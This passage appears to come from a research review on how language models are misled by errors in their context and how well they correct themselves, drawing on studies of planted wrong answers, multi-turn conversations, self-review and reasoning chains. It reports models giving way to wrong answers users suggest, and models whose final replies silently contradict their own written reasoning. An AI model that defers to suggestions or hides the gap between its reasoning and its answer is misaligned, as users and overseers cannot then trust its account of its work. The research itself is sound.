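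*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) compared how GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to a wrong answer in the user's message, as in "I think the correct answer is", and to one in the model's own earlier turns. One test used 43 geometry problems with numerical answers, and the wrong answer came before the question. If a model always solved a problem correctly, the team used a random whole number from 0 to 100 as the wrong answer. They ran similar tests with faulty programs and with opposing views on controversial claims.

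| Test | Measure | Planted in the user's message | Planted in the model's earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape problems | Average fall in accuracy | 39% | 37% |
| Coding problems | Average fall in accuracy | 45% | 36% |
| Controversial claims | Answers that switched sides | 18% | 28% |

When no view was planted, fewer than 5% of answers to the controversial claims took a different side than the model usually took. The coding test used only problems that each model had failed on its first try, so its figures don't apply to programming in general.

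The models' answers moved about as far towards a random number in their own earlier turns as towards one from the user, which is hard to explain as politeness to a person. However, the models had not written the planted turns. The shape problems also tested the effect of suggested answers, whereas a classic anchoring experiment would use a number that nobody had offered as an answer.

Repeating a wrong answer in the context made the models' errors more likely to match it. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller models difficult four-option science questions, with a randomly chosen wrong option planted in the context, and counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched it. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance. When the planted option appeared in two earlier turns, 45% to 87% of wrong answers matched it, depending on the model. After ten turns, the range was 75%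 to 99%.

With a single suggestion from the user, results ranged from 35% for Gemma2-2B, which is close to chance, to 89% for Qwen2.5-3B. The user's suggestion was a stronger anchor than two earlier turns for some models and a weaker one for others.

A 2022 finding by Xu and colleagues, cited in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), may explain the effect of repetition. They showed that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a language model is to write it again. This would apply to correct text too. When Nam and colleagues planted a correct program in five earlier turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same program in all 50 attempts at one coding problem, for which it had previously written 13 different programs.

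Reasoning did not protect the models here as it did in the running-sum task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. This may be because Nam and colleagues planted a wrong answer to the question the model was about to solve. The wrong totals in the running sum answered earlier questions, and the model could ignore them.

Nam and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether reinforcement learning accounts for the protection. Training three small models with rewards for correct answers did little to reduce the influence of planted mistakes. When they added planted mistakes to the training questions, accuracy after earlier wrong turns was 43% higher than with ordinary training. The trained models did not reliably get better at correcting their own answers over several attempts, which requires solving a problem they had initially got wrong.

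Natural errors can act as anchors too. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models tried repeatedly to write programs that passed a set of tests. Showing a model its own failed attempt lowered its success rate by 6.1 percentage points, compared with letting it start afresh. Showing it two correct solutions to other problems made no difference, so the extra text did not cause the drop. The paper attributes the harm to the model reading its own output, but another model's failed attempt at the same problem might have done just as much harm. The effect had disappeared in the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters.

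### Early answers in a conversation

In an ordinary conversation, a model may answer before the user has finished explaining the problem. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens next in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time.

In one example, a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. At this point, the answer appears to be three hours. The user finally mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the answer five hours.

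The instructions covered programming, database queries, software tool calls, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance averaged 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces than when it came in one message. Listing all the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

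The table gives results for six of the models. The second column shows how much of its single-message performance each model kept when the information came in pieces. The last two columns show scores out of 100 on the programming and mathematics tasks when the model first attempted an answer in the first or last fifth of the conversation.

| Model | Performance kept | First answer in first fifth | First answer in last fifth |
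|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 36.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.8% | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.9% | 29.2 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.5% | 41.1 | 63.8 |
| o3 | 64.1% | 21.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 39.5 | 50.2 |

The average score across all 15 models was 30.9 when the first answer came earliest and 64.4 when it came latest. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the others. Laban and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' longer replies contained more assumptions, which the models later confused with the user's requirements.

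The comparison between early and late answers shows only a correlation, since the problems on which a model waits longer may also be easier for it to finish. But other results also suggest that the earlier answers contribute to the errors. In three of the four tasks where Laban and colleagues measured length, successive attempts within a conversation grew longer. The final attempts were often 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, as if the model were adding to its old answer instead of replacing it. Performance also held steady on a translation task, where each turn supplied new sentences that the model could handle separately.

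The most informative test added a final message repeating everything the user had said, so the model had the same information as in the single list, plus the earlier conversation.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then everything repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the information recovered about half of the loss. The rest, 17.9 points for GPT-4o-mini and 14.3 for GPT-4o, came from having the earlier conversation in the context. That conversation included the user's fragments as well as the model's replies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own answers.

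In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the performance loss to a gap between what the user intends and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. Their method for closing that gap substantially reduced the loss. The gap could explain why a model answers too early, but it doesn't by itself explain why the model keeps relying on that answer once the user has supplied the missing facts.

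Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. The loss varied widely by model and task, and doing well on complete instructions didn't predict a smaller loss. They then replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

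When Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. That gain is small compared with the losses that Laban and colleagues measured, though the replacement also removed any useful work in the earlier replies. To check whether the shorter conversations caused the gain, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original. In the 264 conversations in this check, scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacement and 0.069 with the short one, so the content of the replies was responsible.

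They also looked for the reply that made the result worse. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the complete instruction. In each, they replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. Of the 157 conversations from tasks with a right or wrong result, 48.4% went from failure to success with at least one replacement.

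These percentages overstate the influence of any one reply, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and so about six chances to succeed. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference to the result. Many failures therefore included a reply that the model would have done better without, but most replies did no measurable harm.

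## Reviewing a finished answer without outside information

Before an agent builds on a finished answer, it could review and correct it. In the usual procedure, the model answers a question, describes any problems with its answer when given a second prompt, and answers again using that review when given a third. The model's own comments are the only new material it has for the revision. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, whereas correction with external feedback uses information the model didn't generate, such as a test result or a person's reply.

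By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from having a model review and revise its own answers, including about 7 points on school mathematics and 15 on commonsense questions. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains disappeared when the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

### Accuracy before and after a review

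Huang and colleagues tested models on school math word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonSenseQA), and questions that require combining several facts from memory (HotpotQA). GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K questions and all 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while the other models answered 200 from each set. The HotpotQA set had only 100 questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the experimenters compared each answer with the known solution and stopped the process as soon as the model was right.

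| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
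| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

After two reviews, every model was less accurate on every set it answered. Some losses are tiny, such as GPT-4-Turbo's one-point drop on CommonSenseQA, which is two questions out of 200. Others are too large to be chance. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 34 points, so the reviews turned at least 45% of its right answers into wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some wrong ones. By the same calculation, Llama-2 changed at least 41% of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones, and GPT-4 changed at least 7%.

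After reviewing its answers on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept the original 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of her 16 guests won't come, and each bag costs $2. The model subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review it found the double counting and corrected the answer to $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when asked to find problems with this answer, it replied that it had made a mistake in the calculation. Huang and colleagues present this as an example of a failed review.

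A little algebra shows why review is harder to profit from when the model is good. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of right answers that the review spoils, and s the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The new accuracy is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s

which is higher than p only if s/r is greater than p/(1 − p). For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the review had to repair a given wrong answer about three times as readily as it spoiled a given right one. For GPT-4, with 95.5% right at the start, the ratio had to be above 21.

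The wording of the review prompt matters too. GPT-3.5 had been asked to "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. When asked to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer question right on each set of 200, which is not a meaningful change. Llama-2, the weaker model, lost at least 20 points on both sets with every prompt. None of the prompts improved either model's results.

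### Why the earlier gains disappeared

The earlier studies used the known solution to decide when to stop, so the model never revised a correct answer. Under this rule r is zero, and any change can only help. On CommonSenseQA, whose questions have five options, a program that replaced each of GPT-3.5's wrong answers with a randomly chosen untried option would reach about 88% accuracy in two rounds, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work. Most of the gain came from the stopping rule, which can't be used in practice because nobody has the solution in advance.

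Review also takes extra computation, so Huang and colleagues argued that it should be compared with other uses of that computation. One such use is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times from scratch and a program picks the most common answer. They compared self-consistency with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

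| Responses generated | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not applicable |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The paper does not compare voting with self-review directly. Both a single review and a vote among three separate answers take three calls to the model, but GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% with the review and 82.5% with the vote. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different releases of GPT-3.5, but the gap is large.

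Voting works when wrong answers differ from each other and correct answers match. Since the model generates each attempt without seeing the others, a mistake in one can't propagate to the next, whereas a reviewer starts from a context that contains the mistake. Swain and Guttmann described the same difference in dependence between re-adding a column of figures at once and re-adding it a day later. Voting can't remove mistakes that the model makes nearly every time, such as those on the long base-7 multiplications that Liu and colleagues' smallest model never solved, and it requires answers that a program can count.

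### Which experiments were fair

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research on self-correction, mainly papers up to May 2024, and sorted the experiments by what the model had available at each stage. They call an experiment unrealistic if the review uses information that no real user would have, such as the correct answer. They call an experiment unfair if the model got better instructions or more information for the review than for the first attempt, making the first answer worse than it needed to be. In a fair experiment, the first answer is the best the model could produce with the resources available for the review.

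By this standard, checking a program by running it is fair, since the model can't run a program before writing it. Using a search engine only for the review is unfair, since the model could have searched before answering. An unfair experiment may still show that the whole procedure gives good results, but not that the model corrected its best work.

Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 method by Madaan and colleagues, was tested unfairly on some tasks because the prompt for the first answer included worked examples that didn't match the task, while the review prompt gave proper instructions. Huang and colleagues had already found a similar problem in another of its tasks, in which the model must write sentences using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, review raised the share of words used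 from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added an instruction to include every word, the first answers used 81.8%, and the same review lowered this to 75.1%.

After setting aside the unfair and unrealistic experiments, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful intrinsic self-correction on general tasks. They attribute the difficulty to the middle step, feedback, because models revise well when they receive reliable comments but don't write reliable comments on their own reasoning. The survey also found that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it on only some tasks, though many researchers had assumed this was generally true.

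Kamoi and colleagues also set conditions for negative results. Most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including Huang and colleagues' study, used simple review prompts, so a better way of checking might succeed where these failed.

### Tasks and methods where self-review helped

Intrinsic self-correction can work when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If a user asks for politicians born in New York City, the model has to recall a whole list, but it can check each name with a separate question. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking it takes one calculation. Kamoi and colleagues note that most real tasks aren't this easy to check.

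Checking each name separately, as in Zhang and colleagues' recognition test, removes the text that made the name look consistent. The test does not show how many correct answers such a check would reject.

Key condition verification, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to make ordinary questions easy to check. The model hides an important fact in the question, adds its own answer, and solves for the hidden fact. If the result matches the original value, the model keeps its answer. Otherwise it tries again, treating the rejected answer as probably wrong. In Terry's problem, the model would hide the two yogurts a day and ask how many he eats a day if he spends $75 in 30 days. At $5 for four, $75 buys 60 yogurts, or two a day, so the answer passes. An answer of $150 would imply four a day and fail.

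Wu and colleagues reported that the method did better than plain self-review on arithmetic, factual and commonsense questions. Unlike an instruction to look for problems, it gives the model a reason to keep a right answer. It still can't catch every mistake. If the model misreads the offer as $5 for each yogurt, it answers $300. If it repeats the misreading when it works backwards, it finds that $300 buys 60 yogurts, or two a day, and accepts the wrong answer.

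### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may be unable to recognise it, or it may be able to but not do so when the error is its own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own turn, as prefilled text, or in the user's message. For example, the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" was followed by "The answer is 3." One model ended its turn without correcting this text when it was in the model's own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when it was in the user's message.

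This is a test of whether a model corrects itself without anyone asking, whereas Huang and colleagues explicitly asked for a review. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the model corrects an error equally often in the user's message and in its own turn, and 100% means that it never corrects the error in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial errors in the user's message and 42.7% in its own turn, a blind spot of 57%.

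The formula for the blind spot is the same as the one for the degree of dependence, a, if k is taken to be the failure rate after a user's error. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% for 14 openly available models without a reasoning mode, which would correspond to an a of 0.645, somewhat above THERP's high dependence. But k should be the failure rate with no earlier error, and here the context contains the error in both versions. The figure therefore measures only the effect of where the error appears.

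The errors came in three sets. The first had 286 trivial mistakes like the one above. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into 1,313 solutions to GSM8K problems. The third had 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors that another language model had made. The table shows how often the 14 models reached the right answer on average. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn.

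| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's own turn | Own turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though by less. The average blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tsui also tested four of the open models on logic puzzles and object-tracking problems, where the average was 62.8%.

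Tsui concludes that the models can correct these errors but fail to activate that ability. The large effect of adding the single word "Wait" is good evidence for this, since the word contains no information about arithmetic. There are two reasons for caution.

The two versions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in whose error it is. The model has to respond to a user's message, but after its own "The answer is 3.", the message looks complete and the model is most likely to stop. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger blind spot on trivial errors than on either kind of mathematics. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position, and limits his claim to their combined effect.

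All three sets also contain only wrong answers. A word that makes a model revise every answer, right or wrong, would score well on them, just as random changes look good when the experimenter stops once the answer is right. To learn whether "Wait" helps on balance, an experimenter would have to add it after correct answers too and count how many become wrong.

### Errors that the models made themselves

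Tsui also collected natural errors that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the set. The samples were small, from 76 to 274 errors each.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. Even this bound may be slightly too high, because some of the successes could be luck on a second attempt. Moving the error to the user's message didn't help with the remaining errors, roughly nine in ten or more. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch them, or they may have been unable to use it in either position.

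Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted school-mathematics errors in a user's message, but at most 11% of the errors it had made itself. Some of the difference arises because its own errors come partly from harder problems, but when Tsui left out the two hardest groups in one collection, the correction rate rose only from 9.9% to 12.4%. The 64.5% blind spot therefore holds for planted errors, but Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in use. An agent that misreads an invoice may well have made the kind of error that it would fail to correct no matter who wrote the text.

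### Training and the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples developers use to train models to answer questions. He counted words and phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" in collections of these examples. The median example had none in the collections for ordinary models, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models.

To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, almost all of them outside mathematics. On school-mathematics problems with an error planted in the model's own turn, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The average blind spot over the three sets fell by 76%. That figure slightly overstates the gain in self-correction, because the model also became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the sets, which by itself shrinks the measured gap.

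Changing the model's internal activity gave a similar result. Tsui measured the average difference between a model's activity after an error in its own turn and after the same error in a user's message, then shifted the activity towards the user-message state. With the strongest shift, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 31.4% of the school-mathematics errors in its own turn, compared with 2.8% after a random shift of the same size. "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so it probably works in some other way. Tsui ran this experiment on only two small models.

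### The "Spectral Origins" account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. They use a matrix to describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state at one token changes its state at the next, and multiply the matrices for all the tokens in a passage. The product's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether a disturbance grows or dies away when the product is applied repeatedly. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error that keeps growing distorts the model's judgement of it.

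They also give a condition for a word such as "Wait" to work. If κ is the size of the change the word makes to the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, then it should work exactly when

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The theory doesn't establish that errors grow or fade, though the intuition is reasonable. The derivation of this condition ends with the opposite inequality, κ < (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which Petrova and Vejsiu then reverse with a short remark about the worst case. As they admit, the condition has no content when ρ is 1 or more, which is where they say the blind spot occurs. At ρ = 1.31, their estimate for one model, the right-hand side is negative, so any word would satisfy the condition. To account for Tsui's result with "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

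A deeper problem with the main claim is that Petrova and Vejsiu treat an error in the model's own turn as a disturbance of the internal state but one in the user's message as ordinary input. This assumption, rather than ρ, produces the difference between the two cases. But Tsui planted the same text in both versions, and a transformer receives both as tokens and processes them with the same parameters. Petrova and Vejsiu also assume that the internal state passes from one token to the next by simple addition. In a transformer, that addition happens from layer to layer at a single token, and information moves between tokens through attention.

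The reported experiments don't support the theory. One table gives 64.5% as the average blind spot of four models before any intervention, but that is Tsui's figure for his 14 models. The paper's own results for the four models, 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, average 35.7%. The paper also reports that predictions match measurements within 3.2%, but the theory predicts only whether a blind spot exists, and the 3.2% describes a line fitted to the data. It calls the size of its improvement "consistent with the +0.5–2% guideline for theoretical papers", which is an odd way to describe a measurement. Tsui's explanation remains the better one, because his training experiment changed the proposed cause and the blind spot shrank.

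### Newer models

The evidence that review makes answers worse comes from 2023 models. More recent results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on training. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected errors in their own turn more often than errors in a user's message. With its optional reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its own turn, or 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With the mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. Reasoning models make these corrections before they give an answer, so the figures don't show how well they review a finished one.

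Nam and colleagues' training experiment with three small models casts some doubt on that point. Outsiders often can't run Tsui's test on the largest closed models, because most of them don't allow prefilling. The newest closed model in his results is Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025.

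## Recovering from an error during reasoning

A reasoning model can write a wrong step, reject it and go back before it answers, and it can use thousands of tokens to check its work. It recovers from some errors far more often than from others, and the errors that experimenters plant seem to be among the easier ones to correct.

Reasoning models also find mistakes in written work more reliably. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, used a benchmark in which a model reads a worked solution and has to name the first wrong step. GPT-4 identified that step correctly in 44.0% of the multistep arithmetic solutions and 35.0% of the word-sorting ones, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 91.0% and 64.3%. Some reasoning models did worse than GPT-4 on parts of the test. A 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained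 to imitate its larger R1 model's reasoning scored 25.0% on logical deduction, against GPT-4's 40.7%.

### A bad start and a bad step

Finding an error on request is a different task from escaping one in the middle of a problem. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities with the same set of unhelpful thoughts. To test escape, they prefilled the start of a model's reasoning with one of these thoughts and left the rest for the model to continue. Their main experiments used five R1-distilled models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and 2,064 questions in mathematics, science and programming.

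| Planted thought | Content | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling with no facts about the problem | Combined filler phrases that the models often use |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a different question | Took the models' reasoning on other questions |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly changed question | Had OpenAI's o4-mini alter the question, then took the models' reasoning on the new version |
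| Incorrect | Reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer | Took failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model |

One question gives the values of a fifth-degree polynomial at 2 through 7 and asks for its value at 8, which is 3/56. The misdirecting thought instead contains a calculation of a third-degree polynomial's value at 6. The incorrect thought ends with the answer 1/9.

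When asked to judge the thoughts, the larger models recognised irrelevant ones almost perfectly. They were much worse at recognising incorrect thoughts, and judged them less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch. When the same thoughts were placed at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy on the questions fell for all four kinds, including those the models could easily recognise. Every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly without a planted thought, but in the worst case a planted thought cut that accuracy by 92% in relative terms.

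This percentage loss equals the degree of dependence, a, if k is the failure rate without the planted thought. The worst case is therefore a = 0.92, close to complete dependence, although the second "action" is the whole remaining solution rather than the next step.

Von Recum and colleagues found a far smaller effect. They considered Yang and colleagues' set-up unrealistic because the planted text doesn't come from the model's own work on the question. They therefore collected chains of reasoning from nine open models on 600 competition mathematics problems that all the models had solved. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, changed it in one of seven ways, and had the model that wrote it generate eight continuations.

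For two of the changes, another model added a correct next step or paraphrased everything so far. For two more, the team scrambled the last step with random characters or replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The remaining three were meant to mislead: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of reasoning about an unrelated topic. For five of these changes, the table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer, both on average over the nine models and for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

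| Change | Nine models, at 10% | Nine models, at 90% | Smallest model, at 10% | Smallest model, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | 96.0% | 98.5% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| Wrong step | 95.3% | 98.1% | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Random characters | 93.0% | 96.7% | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 90.7% | 92.3% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
| Unrelated opening | 86.2% | 93.5% | 82.5% | 87.4% |

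Early changes lowered accuracy more than late ones, probably because a late change leaves more correct work in the context. The correct step is the fairest comparison for the wrong step, since in both cases the model continues from another model's sentence. At the 10% mark, the wrong step lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the correct step did on average, so a is about 0.007. For the smallest model, a is about 0.04, just under THERP's value for low dependence.

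The studies' designs can explain why their estimates of the same quantity differ so much (0.92 and 0.007). Von Recum and colleagues changed one step after some correct reasoning, on problems that every model could solve. Yang and colleagues inserted a thought at the start, and their full-length incorrect thoughts ended with a stated final answer, after which a model has little reason to continue. Some of the damage may come from starting the model at the end of an apparently finished solution, as in Tsui's test.

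That can't be the whole explanation, because the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, which has no conclusion, also did harm. In this test the smallest of the R1-distilled models was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although larger models were better at recognising the same thoughts. Larger models generally recovered better in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, but one of them, EXAONE-Deep-32B, was right in only 48.7% of continuations after an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, compared with 99.3% after a wrong step.

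An agent that makes a slip while working on the right task is much better placed to recover than one that has misunderstood the task, because it can check the slip against the problem statement and its earlier steps. When an agent has misunderstood the task, every later step may be consistent with the misunderstanding.

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into models' reasoning on logic puzzles, with one paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% with one wrong step to 99.1% with five. The accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. The team also had models continue each other's altered chains. QwQ-32B reached the right answer for 97.1% of the chains that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model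 did so for only 67.1% of the chains that QwQ-32B had begun. In this test, the ability of the model that continued the chain mattered much more than the quality of the text it inherited.

Recovering from an error takes extra reasoning. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models generated 9% to 32% more text than in their original chains. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus generated about 390% more, but it also generated about 400% more after a correct step, so the error explains little of the extra length.

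### Doubt, with and without a correction

Models often marked a recovery with a word such as "Wait". In one of von Recum and colleagues' examples, the planted false fact was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives a result 10 less than the number with a 5 in front of it. The model wrote that this was "not quite right", returned to the problem statement, and set up the correct equation. The team used another language model as a classifier, which labelled 15.3% of sentences in unaltered reasoning as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after the team altered the reasoning and returned to normal within about five sentences. Some of the doubt followed correct steps, which the models then checked and accepted.

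Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It kept the content of the reasoning but removed most of its hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Of the seven changes, it lowered accuracy most consistently. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central mechanism of recovery. Accuracy may also have fallen because the paraphrases lost information. GPT-5.1 judged only 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

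A model can also doubt its work and still fail. Yang and colleagues read 30 failed attempts by the 70-billion-parameter model after a short irrelevant thought. In 29 of them the model re-examined its work at least once, but it only checked steps within the wrong line of reasoning and never noticed that it was answering a different question. In 30 successful attempts, the model noticed the mistake in 16, returned to the right question only when writing its response in nine, and was right by chance in five.

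Prompting the models to doubt their reasoning helped only partly. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. On logic puzzles, Von Recum and colleagues found that adding "Wait" gained 20.5 points after an unrelated opening at the 10% mark. It gained less than one point after a wrong step, where most models had little room to improve.

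### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting its reasoning. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted one arithmetic error at the start of a model's reasoning. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there, concluded that ten eggs were left, and ended its reasoning with $20. In its reply to the user, however, it wrote that 3 + 4 = 7, that nine eggs were left, and that Janet earned $18.

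Three R1-distilled models ended their reasoning with a wrong answer but gave the right one in their reply on 55% to 77% of the altered school-mathematics problems and 41% to 58% of the altered harder ones. They openly corrected the error on fewer than 6% of the school problems. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error in its reasoning on 42.7% of the school problems and 81.9% of the harder ones, and it gave a right reply after wrong reasoning on 20.1% of the school problems.

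Phan and colleagues propose that the models detect the error internally without writing about it. They tested two other explanations. If the models had memorised the answers, they should fail on new problems, but the R1-distilled models still recovered silently on more than 68% of problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with new numbers and names. If the models ignored their reasoning and solved the question again, hiding the question should prevent recovery, but the R1-distilled models still answered correctly after wrong reasoning on 41% to 67% of the school problems.

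A simpler explanation for the second test is that the model may have corrected the error without detecting it. The planted text about Janet's eggs contains the numbers 3 and 4, so a model can add them again while writing its reply, even without seeing the question. Agents could benefit from this only if the original numbers are still in the context.

There is some evidence of an internal signal linked to recovery. The team measured the average difference between a model's internal activity when it answered correctly after wrong reasoning and when it answered correctly after right reasoning. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on the altered school problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The gains were much smaller on ordinary problems, and no model solved more than one extra problem out of the 30 on the 2024 AIME,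 a mathematics competition for school students.

### Errors that nobody planted

The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On unaltered school problems, Phan and colleagues found that the models gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on at most 1.9% of all questions. Because the reasoning was right on the great majority of questions, this amounts to about 5% to 11% of the reasoning chains that ended wrong, depending on the model. The R1-distilled model with 14 billion parameters recovered in about 7% of these chains, compared with at least 77% after a planted error.

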